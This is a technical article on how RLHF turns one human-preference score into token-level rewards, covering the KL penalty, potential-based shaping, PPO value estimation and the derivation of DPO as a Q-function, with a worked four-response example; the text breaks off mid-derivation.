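# Sequence-level rewards in language-model fine-tuning and the Markov reward framework

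## Rewards, Markov decision processes and text generated token by token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgments of the text it produces. Given a text, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce a complete response to a prompt, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special end-of-sequence token.

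RLHF first became popular on simulated robot locomotion and Atari games, where people's preferences between behaviours were used in place of a score. OpenAI applied it to language models at scale in 2022, with InstructGPT. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains why language models needed such a method. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text the way its training data would, which is a different goal from doing what a user wants. Nobody can write down a formula to train on for an aim such as being funny, but people can say which of two jokes is better. RLHF turns such comparisons into a numerical score and trains the model to increase it.

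A person reads a whole response and judges it once, but the model being trained picks one token at a time, often hundreds per answer, and the theory behind the training algorithm assumes a reward for each step. The same mismatch arises with correctness scores for a final answer and pass-or-fail results from code tests, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also list in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. None of these methods scores individual tokens. Researchers therefore have to either turn the single score into rewards for individual tokens or describe the problem without reference to tokens, and they sometimes do both in the same training run.

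### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model has so far written "The capital is". The *state* is the situation before the next choice, here the prompt plus those three words. The *action* is the choice, say the token "Canberra". A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The language model is the policy, and in this state it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, which for text means the prompt and every token up to the end. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

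Each action in each state comes with a reward r(s, a), a number. The *return* adds up the rewards along one trajectory of T steps:

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

If "Canberra" earns a reward of 1 and every other token earns 0, a correct answer has a return of 1 when γ = 1. The factor γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more. The usual setting for language models is 1, as Yang and colleagues report, because every response has a finite length. At a discount of 0.99, a reward 500 tokens away counts for less than 1 percent of its value, so a model trained that way would get a higher return by finishing good answers quickly.

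Two further functions describe what to expect from a half-written answer. With γ = 1 they are:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t} r(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t} r(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big]$$

The *value function* V is the average return from a state onward when the policy chooses every action. The *Q-function* is the average return when the next action is fixed and the policy chooses the rest. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model always stops after naming a city. Then after "The capital is", the Q-function is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", and the value of the state is 0.8, the chance that the model picks the right city. The *advantage* of an action is Q − V, which is 0.2 for "Canberra" and −0.8 for "Sydney". If the model sometimes corrected itself after writing "Sydney",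 the Q-value of "Sydney" would be higher, because Q averages over whatever the policy might write next.

A *Markov reward* depends on the current state and action, and possibly on the next state, but on nothing earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition for its theorems. Whether a given rule meets it depends on what the state records. For example, a rule that subtracts one point whenever a token repeats the one before it is Markov if the state contains the text so far, but not if the state is only a count of the tokens written, because the reward would then depend on an earlier token that the state doesn't record.

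### The token-level MDP is a tree

For language models the usual state is the whole text. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response. The token-level MDP then has

$$s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=y_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=(x,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

The first state is the prompt alone. Each transition deterministically appends the chosen token, so the only randomness is in the model's sampling. The process stops at the end-of-sequence token or, as in *Hista and Numca* (2026), at a maximum length. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, add a terminal reward, where the last token receives the score R(x, y) of the whole response and every earlier token receives zero. The expected return of the token-level process then equals the expected score of a response, so maximizing one maximizes the other.

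No state in this process recurs, because every action makes the text longer. Two different paths also cannot lead to the same state. In *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, Siboni (2026) calls such processes history-injective, meaning that exactly one history reaches each state, and contrasts them with a robot arm, whose joints can reach the same position by many different movements. The states form a tree with the prompt at its root, a branch for every possible token and a finished response at the end of each path. Two token sequences that spell the same string count as two states. The states still form a tree with some kinds of outside randomness. If a model calls a search tool and the result enters the text, the result is unpredictable, but the state records it, so the path remains unique.

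The one small exception is that paths can merge after the last reward. Han and Hu send a finished response to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which gives no reward. The paths merge there if all responses share that state.

The tree makes the Markov condition much weaker than it sounds, because each state includes the history. A rule that takes off a point when an answer contradicts its own first sentence is therefore an ordinary Markov reward, even though it depends on earlier text. The same is true of any score that depends only on the prompt and the response, but not of a judgment about something outside the text, such as how often the model gives the same answer on other occasions.

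When the state consists of the prompt and every token generated so far, the number of possible states is very large. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used in the LLaMA models. Ten tokens into a response, a single prompt can lead to about 10⁴⁵ states. A training run visits only a tiny fraction of them, and most of those only once, so whatever the model learns about one state has to carry over to others through the network's representation of text.

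### The whole response as one action

The other common description is a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with a single step in which the agent sees a context, picks one of several options (called "arms") and collects a reward. For a language model, the context is the prompt, the arm is an entire response and the reward is R(x, y). No steps follow the choice, so the Q-function is the reward. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many RLHF implementations treat the entire completion as a single action.

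Classical RLHF mixes the bandit and token-level descriptions. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that practitioners learn the reward as though the problem were a bandit and then optimize it token by token, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They call this "an interesting contradiction". It doesn't change the goal, since with a terminal reward both descriptions give every policy the same expected score. But the bandit description assigns no value to a partial answer, so an algorithm that relies on it can't identify which token made the answer worse.

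### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one on a scale, so RLHF needs a link between comparisons and scores. The standard link is the *Bradley–Terry model*. For a prompt x and two responses, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first to

$$P(y^{1}\succ y^{2}\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y^{1})}}{e^{R(x,y^{1})}+e^{R(x,y^{2})}}=\sigma\big(R(x,y^{1})-R(x,y^{2})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

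Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Engineers fit a reward model, usually another neural network, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Responses that score 1 and 0 produce the same predictions as responses that score 101 and 100, so comparisons between answers to one prompt cannot determine the absolute level of that prompt's scores. The token-level version of the formula, which Rafailov and colleagues also give, replaces each score with the sum of the token rewards along the response. This leaves even more undetermined, because any two ways of dividing the same total among the tokens predict the same human choices, however many comparisons people supply.

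### The reference model and the KL penalty

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and it can assign wrong scores to text unlike anything in that set. A policy that chased the score without restraint could end up in just such text. RLHF therefore keeps the trained model close to a *reference model*, the model from which fine-tuning starts. This is often a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. The objective for a prompt x becomes

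$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

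The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β controls how heavily the divergence is penalised. The larger β is, the closer the trained model stays to its starting point, even when moving further would increase the reward.

Unlike the human judgment, this penalty divides over tokens without any further decision. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

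$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Each token therefore has its own share of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues write the same objective slightly differently. They put β log π_ref inside the reward for each token and add a separate bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's choices. These two terms add up to the KL penalty.

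### A tree with four responses

A very small example is enough to check most claims about these quantities by hand. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response stops after two tokens, so no end-of-sequence token is needed. From a single prompt x, the first token leads to the state (x, a) or (x, b), and the second completes one of four responses. The reference model gives each token a probability of one half in every state. Both β and γ equal 1.

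| Response | State before the second token | Sequence-level reward R | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (x, a) | 2 | 1/4 |
| ab | (x, a) | 0 | 1/4 |
| ba | (x, b) | 1 | 1/4 |
| bb | (x, b) | 1 | 1/4 |

In this tree, the second token determines whether the response is the best or the worst if the first token is *a*, but makes no difference if the first token is *b*.

A score of 2 for the two-token response aa doesn't specify how much of the 2 belongs to each token. A terminal reward gives the tokens 0 and 2, while an even split gives them 1 and 1. Both total 2, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons of finished responses cannot distinguish them. This raises the questions of how to turn the score into token-level rewards, and whether the choice of division changes what the model learns or only how fast it learns.

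Rafailov and colleagues show that a language model can be read as a Q-function for some token-level reward, so the sequence-level reward need not be explicitly divided among tokens. This reading might recover which tokens contributed to the score, or it might only restate the total in another notation.

Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments, such as requiring a robot to always move in the same direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes this as a result about rewards that are Markov with respect to the environment's own states. In the token-level tree, those states already contain the whole history of the text. The remaining question is which of the limits still apply there, and whether any of them affect the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness that people use to train language models.

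## Summaries and instructions: one preference reward paid at the last token

InstructGPT's training method came from work on simulated robots and video games, where the agent received a reward at every step. OpenAI adapted it to text in three projects between 2019 and 2022. All three turned human judgment into a single reward at the end of the response.

### From short clips to whole texts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on robotics tasks and Atari games without using the tasks' own scores. Contractors watched two 1-to-2-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward for each observation and action. To predict a contractor's choice, the program summed the rewards within each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. It did not discount later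 rewards, which assumes people don't care when in a clip something good happens. The agent then received the learned reward at every step. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) kept the same design, with clips of 25 steps.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) changed the unit of comparison to a model's whole output for a prompt. The team fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. People chose the best of four outputs for the same prompt, because extra options make better use of the time spent reading the prompt. The reward model gave each output one score. With 5,000 such choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model's story continuations to the original model's 86 percent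 of the time. The summarization models, trained with 60,000 choices, mostly copied whole sentences from the article, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They specify that the reward model scores only whole summaries, that an episode ends with the end-of-sequence token, and that the discount is 1. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

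The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended the method from summaries to general requests. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Responses could be about 1,000 tokens long. The paper describes the environment as a bandit but also applies a KL penalty at each token.

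### The reward at each token

With R(x, y) for the reward model's score and T for the last position in the response, PPO receives the reward

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{if }t=T,\\0&\text{if }t<T.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, choosing that token subtracts about 0.014 from the reward. A response of 200 such tokens would lose about 2.8, which is more than the lead of 2 that corresponds to an 88 percent preference. Choosing a token to which the trained model gives a lower probability than the reference model does adds slightly to the reward, but the average penalty in any state is never negative.

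*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole KL penalty at the end-of-sequence token instead. Each response has the same total either way.

The terminal reward is Markov because the last state and the last action together contain the whole response. A video game's current screen doesn't show everything that came before, so Christiano and colleagues let their Atari reward depend on the preceding four observations. They suggest that an agent with only a partial view of its environment might need a reward that depends on the whole sequence.

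### Why the token-level and bandit objectives agree

The KL divergence between two distributions over responses splits into divergences between next-token distributions. This is the *chain rule* for KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

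The first equality is the token-by-token sum given earlier. The second holds because, in any given state, the average log-ratio over the tokens the policy might choose is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

Adding up the PPO rewards with no discount then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

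which is the bandit objective. The equation holds for every policy, so the two descriptions rank all policies identically. (Some critics call the token-level MDP degenerate for this reason.)

We can check this on the four-response tree. Take a policy that chooses *a* first with probability 3/4. After *a* it chooses *a* again with probability 3/4, and after *b* it chooses either token with probability 1/2. The divergence at the first token is 0.131. At the second token it is 0.131 after *a* and zero after *b*, which averages to 0.098. The sum is 0.229, the same as the divergence computed directly from the probabilities of the four responses. The policy's expected score is 1.375, so with β = 1 the objective is about 1.15 in both descriptions, compared with 1 for the reference model.

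### What a discount would change

With a discount factor γ below 1, a response of T tokens would contribute γ^(T−1)·R(x, y) instead of R(x, y). Suppose a 24-token summary scores 1.0 and a 48-token summary scores 1.2. At γ = 0.99 their discounted scores are 0.79 and 0.75, so discounting would favor the summary that people like less.

Discounting has the opposite effect on negative scores. A score of −1 becomes −0.79 after 24 tokens but −0.62 after 48, so the model would benefit from making a bad summary longer. Negative scores are common because Stiennon and colleagues shift the reward model's output so that the human-written summaries average zero. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine where zero should be. Without a discount, the shift is harmless because adding a constant to every score for a prompt adds the same amount to every policy's objective. With a discount, the choice of zero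 would determine which responses the model should shorten and which it should lengthen. The discount would also give KL penalties less weight on later tokens than on earlier ones.

Even with a discount of 1, training can favour longer answers, because people may prefer them. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered people's preference for these over the human-written ones by about 5 percent.

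### Why the KL penalty is not an ordinary reward

An ordinary reward for a given state and action is fixed, but the KL penalty changes as the model learns. In the four-response tree, the penalty for choosing *a* first is zero at the start of training, when both models give that choice a probability of 1/2. If the trained model later gives it a probability of 3/4, the penalty for the same choice in the same state is 0.41. Davidov and colleagues make this dependence explicit by including the policy π as an argument of their reward function.

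The KL penalty also changes what kind of policy is best. With a fixed reward, a policy's expected return is a weighted average of the totals of individual responses, so always giving the response with the highest total is optimal. In the tree, a policy that always writes aa scores 2 without the penalty and 2 − log 4, or about 0.61, with it, which is worse than the 1.15 of the mixed policy above. The best policy under the penalty gives all four responses some probability. A fixed reward could make such a mixture optimal only by giving all four the same total, which would make every other policy optimal too. The penalty is therefore better described as a *regularizer*, a term in the objective that depends on the policy itself.

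PPO can still treat the penalty as a reward when it calculates an update. For a model with parameters θ, the gradient of the penalty term is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

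The last term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The remaining terms are the gradient for a fixed reward equal to the current value of the penalty. The program can therefore compute the log-ratios for a batch of responses and hold them constant during the update, as long as it recomputes them for the next batch.

Engineers also use the KL penalty to help define the task. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a story and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they adjusted the penalty's weight, β, during training, raising it when the model moved further from the reference model than they wanted.

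### Moving reward between tokens

The terminal reward assigns the whole score to the last token, but the score can be divided among the tokens in other ways that give the same total. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a general way to move reward between steps without changing the optimal policy. Their method, potential-based shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, called a *potential*. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal in some MDP.

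For text, a more exact statement holds. Let r and r′ be two token-level rewards for responses to a prompt x, with γ = 1. They give every complete response the same total exactly when some potential Φ, equal to zero at the prompt and at every finished response, satisfies

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

at every token.

To prove this, suppose first that such a Φ exists. Adding up the equation along a response cancels every potential except those at the two ends:

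$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r'(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)=\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)=0.$$

Now suppose instead that the totals agree. Define Φ(s) as the sum of r′ − r over all the tokens between the prompt and s. This gives one value per state because only one path in the tree leads to each state. At the prompt, the sum has no terms, so Φ is zero. At a finished response, Φ is the difference between the two totals, which is also zero. Adding one more token changes the sum by r′ − r for that token, as the equation requires. ∎

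In the four-response tree, only the states (x, a) and (x, b) can have a nonzero potential. Each pair below shows the rewards for the two tokens of a response, without the KL penalty.

| Response | Total | Terminal reward | Φ(x,a) = 1, Φ(x,b) = 1 | Φ(x,a) = 2, Φ(x,b) = 1 | Φ(x,a) = −3, Φ(x,b) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | −3, 5 |
| ab | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | −3, 3 |
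| ba | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| bb | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The potentials 1 and 1 are the average scores the reference model would get from each state. The potentials 2 and 1 are the best scores available from each state, and they already make starting with *a* look better than starting with *b*. The value −3 is deliberately misleading, because it makes the first token of the best response look very bad and makes up the difference at the second token.

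All four divisions predict the same choices, so comparisons between complete responses cannot show which one is correct, or whether people have any particular division in mind. A method that infers token rewards from these comparisons must take the division from another source, such as the form of its model.

The ambiguity is actually slightly larger, because Φ at the prompt can take any value. A nonzero value shifts the totals of all responses to that prompt equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define potentials that must be zero at terminal states but can take another constant value at initial states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from an expert's behaviour instead of comparisons leaves a similar ambiguity.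 When the objective includes an entropy bonus, that behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping, apart from changes in situations that the expert never encounters.

Comparisons of the clips used by Christiano and colleagues can rule out ways of dividing reward among steps that comparisons of whole responses cannot. Shaping changes a clip's total by the potential at its end minus the potential at its start, and this difference usually varies between clips. This reasoning assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Someone who prefers a clip because the robot looks about to succeed is already judging future rewards.

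Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. That condition holds here for finding the best policy, since all the divisions give each policy the same objective. The divisions also give each token the same advantage, Q − V, under a given policy, because shaping lowers the value of a state and the Q-value of every action in it by the same amount, Φ(s). Under the reference model, the second *a* in aa has an advantage of 1 in all four columns of the table, even though its reward ranges from 0 to 5. The comparisons therefore determine each token's advantage under a chosen policy, if they are numerous and the Bradley–Terry model is right. But the advantages change with the policy. Under the reference model, starting with *b* is as good as starting with *a*, while under a policy that always makes the best second choice,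 it is worse by 1.

### Learning from a single score

The main practical objection to terminal rewards is that they provide very little information, only one score for an answer of perhaps 1,000 tokens. Chaudhari and colleagues list this sparsity among the limitations of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the task's real reward. They suggest the learned reward may have been better shaped.

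Sparse rewards have nevertheless worked well enough to train useful models. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries with several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models. The objection therefore mostly concerns how many responses training requires and how noisy the updates are.

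PPO deals with the problem by training a second network to estimate the value function, which, leaving aside the KL penalty, is the expected score of an unfinished response. After each token, the program calculates

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

with V = 0 once the response has ended. If a token makes a good summary less likely, V falls and δ is negative, even though no reward has arrived yet. This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. If V is exact, δ equals the advantage of the token.

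Since a learned V has errors, PPO usually combines the δ for a token with those for later tokens, multiplying each later δ by a factor λ for every step it is ahead. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. For the first token of a 48-token summary, the final δ, which contains the actual score, has a weight of only 9 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on V's predictions for the tokens in between. Unlike γ, λ changes only how the program estimates the advantages, not the objective.

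A good starting point for V therefore matters. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for tabular learning methods, which store a separate Q-value for each state and action, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting with Q-values based on the potential. Stiennon and colleagues started their value network from a copy of the reward model, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT. This is only loosely analogous to Wiewiora's result, because the reward model had learned to score only complete responses, and its output for half a summary is a first guess. Stiennon and colleagues also kept the value network separate from the policy, because training a shared network could damage the language model early in training.

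Davidov and colleagues provide evidence that unfinished text can predict the final score. They trained a small network on a language model's internal activations to estimate, at every token, the probability that its answer to a maths problem would be correct. They stopped the model whenever the estimate fell below a threshold. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 answered 16 percent correctly. When the method withheld 90 percent of its answers, 64 percent of the rest were correct, compared with 34 percent for simpler stopping methods. But credit assignment is harder than spotting a failing solution, because one token often changes the chance of success by less than the error in the estimate.

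Han and Hu say the value of unfinished text is hard to estimate, and some training methods avoid estimating it. They generate several responses to the same prompt, subtract the group's average score from each response's score, and assign the difference to every token in that response. In the four-response tree under the reference model, both tokens of aa receive 1, both tokens of ab receive −1, and the tokens of ba and bb receive 0. Over many samples, the credit for starting with *a* averages to zero, which is the correct advantage, while the second *a* still receives 1. In any single response, however, much of the credit can be wrong, and a longer response has more tokens whose errors have to cancel out.

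## Direct preference optimization read as a Q-function

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, whereas PPO and the group-based methods draw new responses from the model throughout training and score each one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by treating the whole response as one action. A year later, in *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss in the token-level MDP. That derivation is the source of the slogan that a language model is secretly a Q-function.

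### The best policy in closed form

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(R/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizing constant Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on any particular response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

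$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

To see why π* is optimal, substitute this expression for R into the objective. For any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. The objective's value there is β log Z(x).

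In the four-response tree, with β = 1, the constant is Z = (e² + 1 + e + e)/4 = 3.456. The optimal probabilities are 0.534 for aa, 0.072 for ab and 0.197 each for ba and bb. The optimal policy π* achieves an objective value of log Z = 1.240, compared with 1 for the reference model and 1.146 for the mixed policy of the previous section. The gap of 0.094 between the mixed policy and π* is exactly the mixed policy's KL divergence from π*.

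The formula doesn't produce a usable language model by itself, because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and nobody can compute that sum for real text.

### Training on comparisons alone

DPO avoids the sum by using the formula in reverse. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels, leaving

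$$P(y^{1}\succ y^{2}\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^{1}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{1}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^{2}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{2}\mid x)}\right).$$

The tree confirms this for aa and ab. Their log-ratios are 0.760 and −1.240, which differ by 2, as the scores do.

Engineers now put the model they are training, π_θ, in place of π* and adjust it until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y^w for the preferred response and y^l for the rejected one, the loss is

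$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the *implicit reward*. Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, two from each model, and no reward model or value network.

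Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight that depends on how wrongly the implicit rewards rank the pair. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has the same weight. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, all tokens in a response also get the same weight, much as in the group-based methods. Any difference between tokens has to emerge from many comparisons and from how the network generalizes across texts.

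DPO usually uses a small β. At the 2023 paper's default of 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 to predict an 88 percent preference, which is an average of 0.1 per token over 200 tokens. In the paper's test on Reddit summaries, with β = 0.5, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and preferred PPO's at most 57 percent of the time. The largest models in these experiments had about 6 billion parameters.

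Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2023 that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't restrict which rewards DPO can learn, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. They treat two sequence-level rewards as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one log-ratio, R − β log Z. It is unique because adding f(x) to a log-ratio multiplies every probability by exp(f(x)/β), and the results add up to 1 only if f(x) = 0. In the tree, the log-ratio reward is the original score minus 1.240.

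### The same loss, token by token

In the bandit description, the Q-value of a response is its score. The Q-value of a token also includes the value of everything that might follow it, so a token-level derivation has to relate rewards to Q-values first. *From r to Q* does this with the *soft Bellman equation*. Here the term β log π_ref counts as part of the reward, and the entropy bonus supplies the rest of the KL penalty:

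$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

with V* = 0 once the response has ended. The *soft value* V* measures how well the best policy can do from a state onward, including the penalty. It has this logarithmic form because choosing a token is a small version of choosing a response. In each state, the policy maximizes its expected Q-value plus β times its entropy, and the calculation from the bandit case gives the solution

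$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

This is a *softmax*, the function that language models already use to turn their *logits*, one raw output number per token in the vocabulary, into probabilities. If a model samples from the softmax of its logits, then β times the logits can serve as Q*. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes this reading of a DPO-trained model and uses the resulting values to train a smaller model.

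The rest is algebra. The softmax formula gives Q* = V* + β log π*. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

When we add this up along a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All of them cancel, and the value at the end is zero, so

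$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_1)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The first state is the prompt, which both responses in a comparison share, so V*(s₁) cancels in the token-level Bradley–Terry formula just as β log Z(x) did before. The two quantities are equal. This leaves the DPO loss with each log-probability written as a sum over tokens.

An engineer would therefore run the same code under either derivation. The token-level version adds an interpretation of the individual terms:

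$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The implicit reward of a token is its own reward plus the change in soft value that it causes. This is the token's advantage under the optimal policy, provided β log π_ref counts as part of the penalty and not as part of the reward. (With the Q* defined above, Q* − V* is β log π* alone.)

### Solving the tree backward

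The four-response tree is small enough to calculate every quantity, starting from the last token. After *a*, the second token leads to a score of 2 or 0, and the reference model gives each choice a probability of one half. The soft value is therefore

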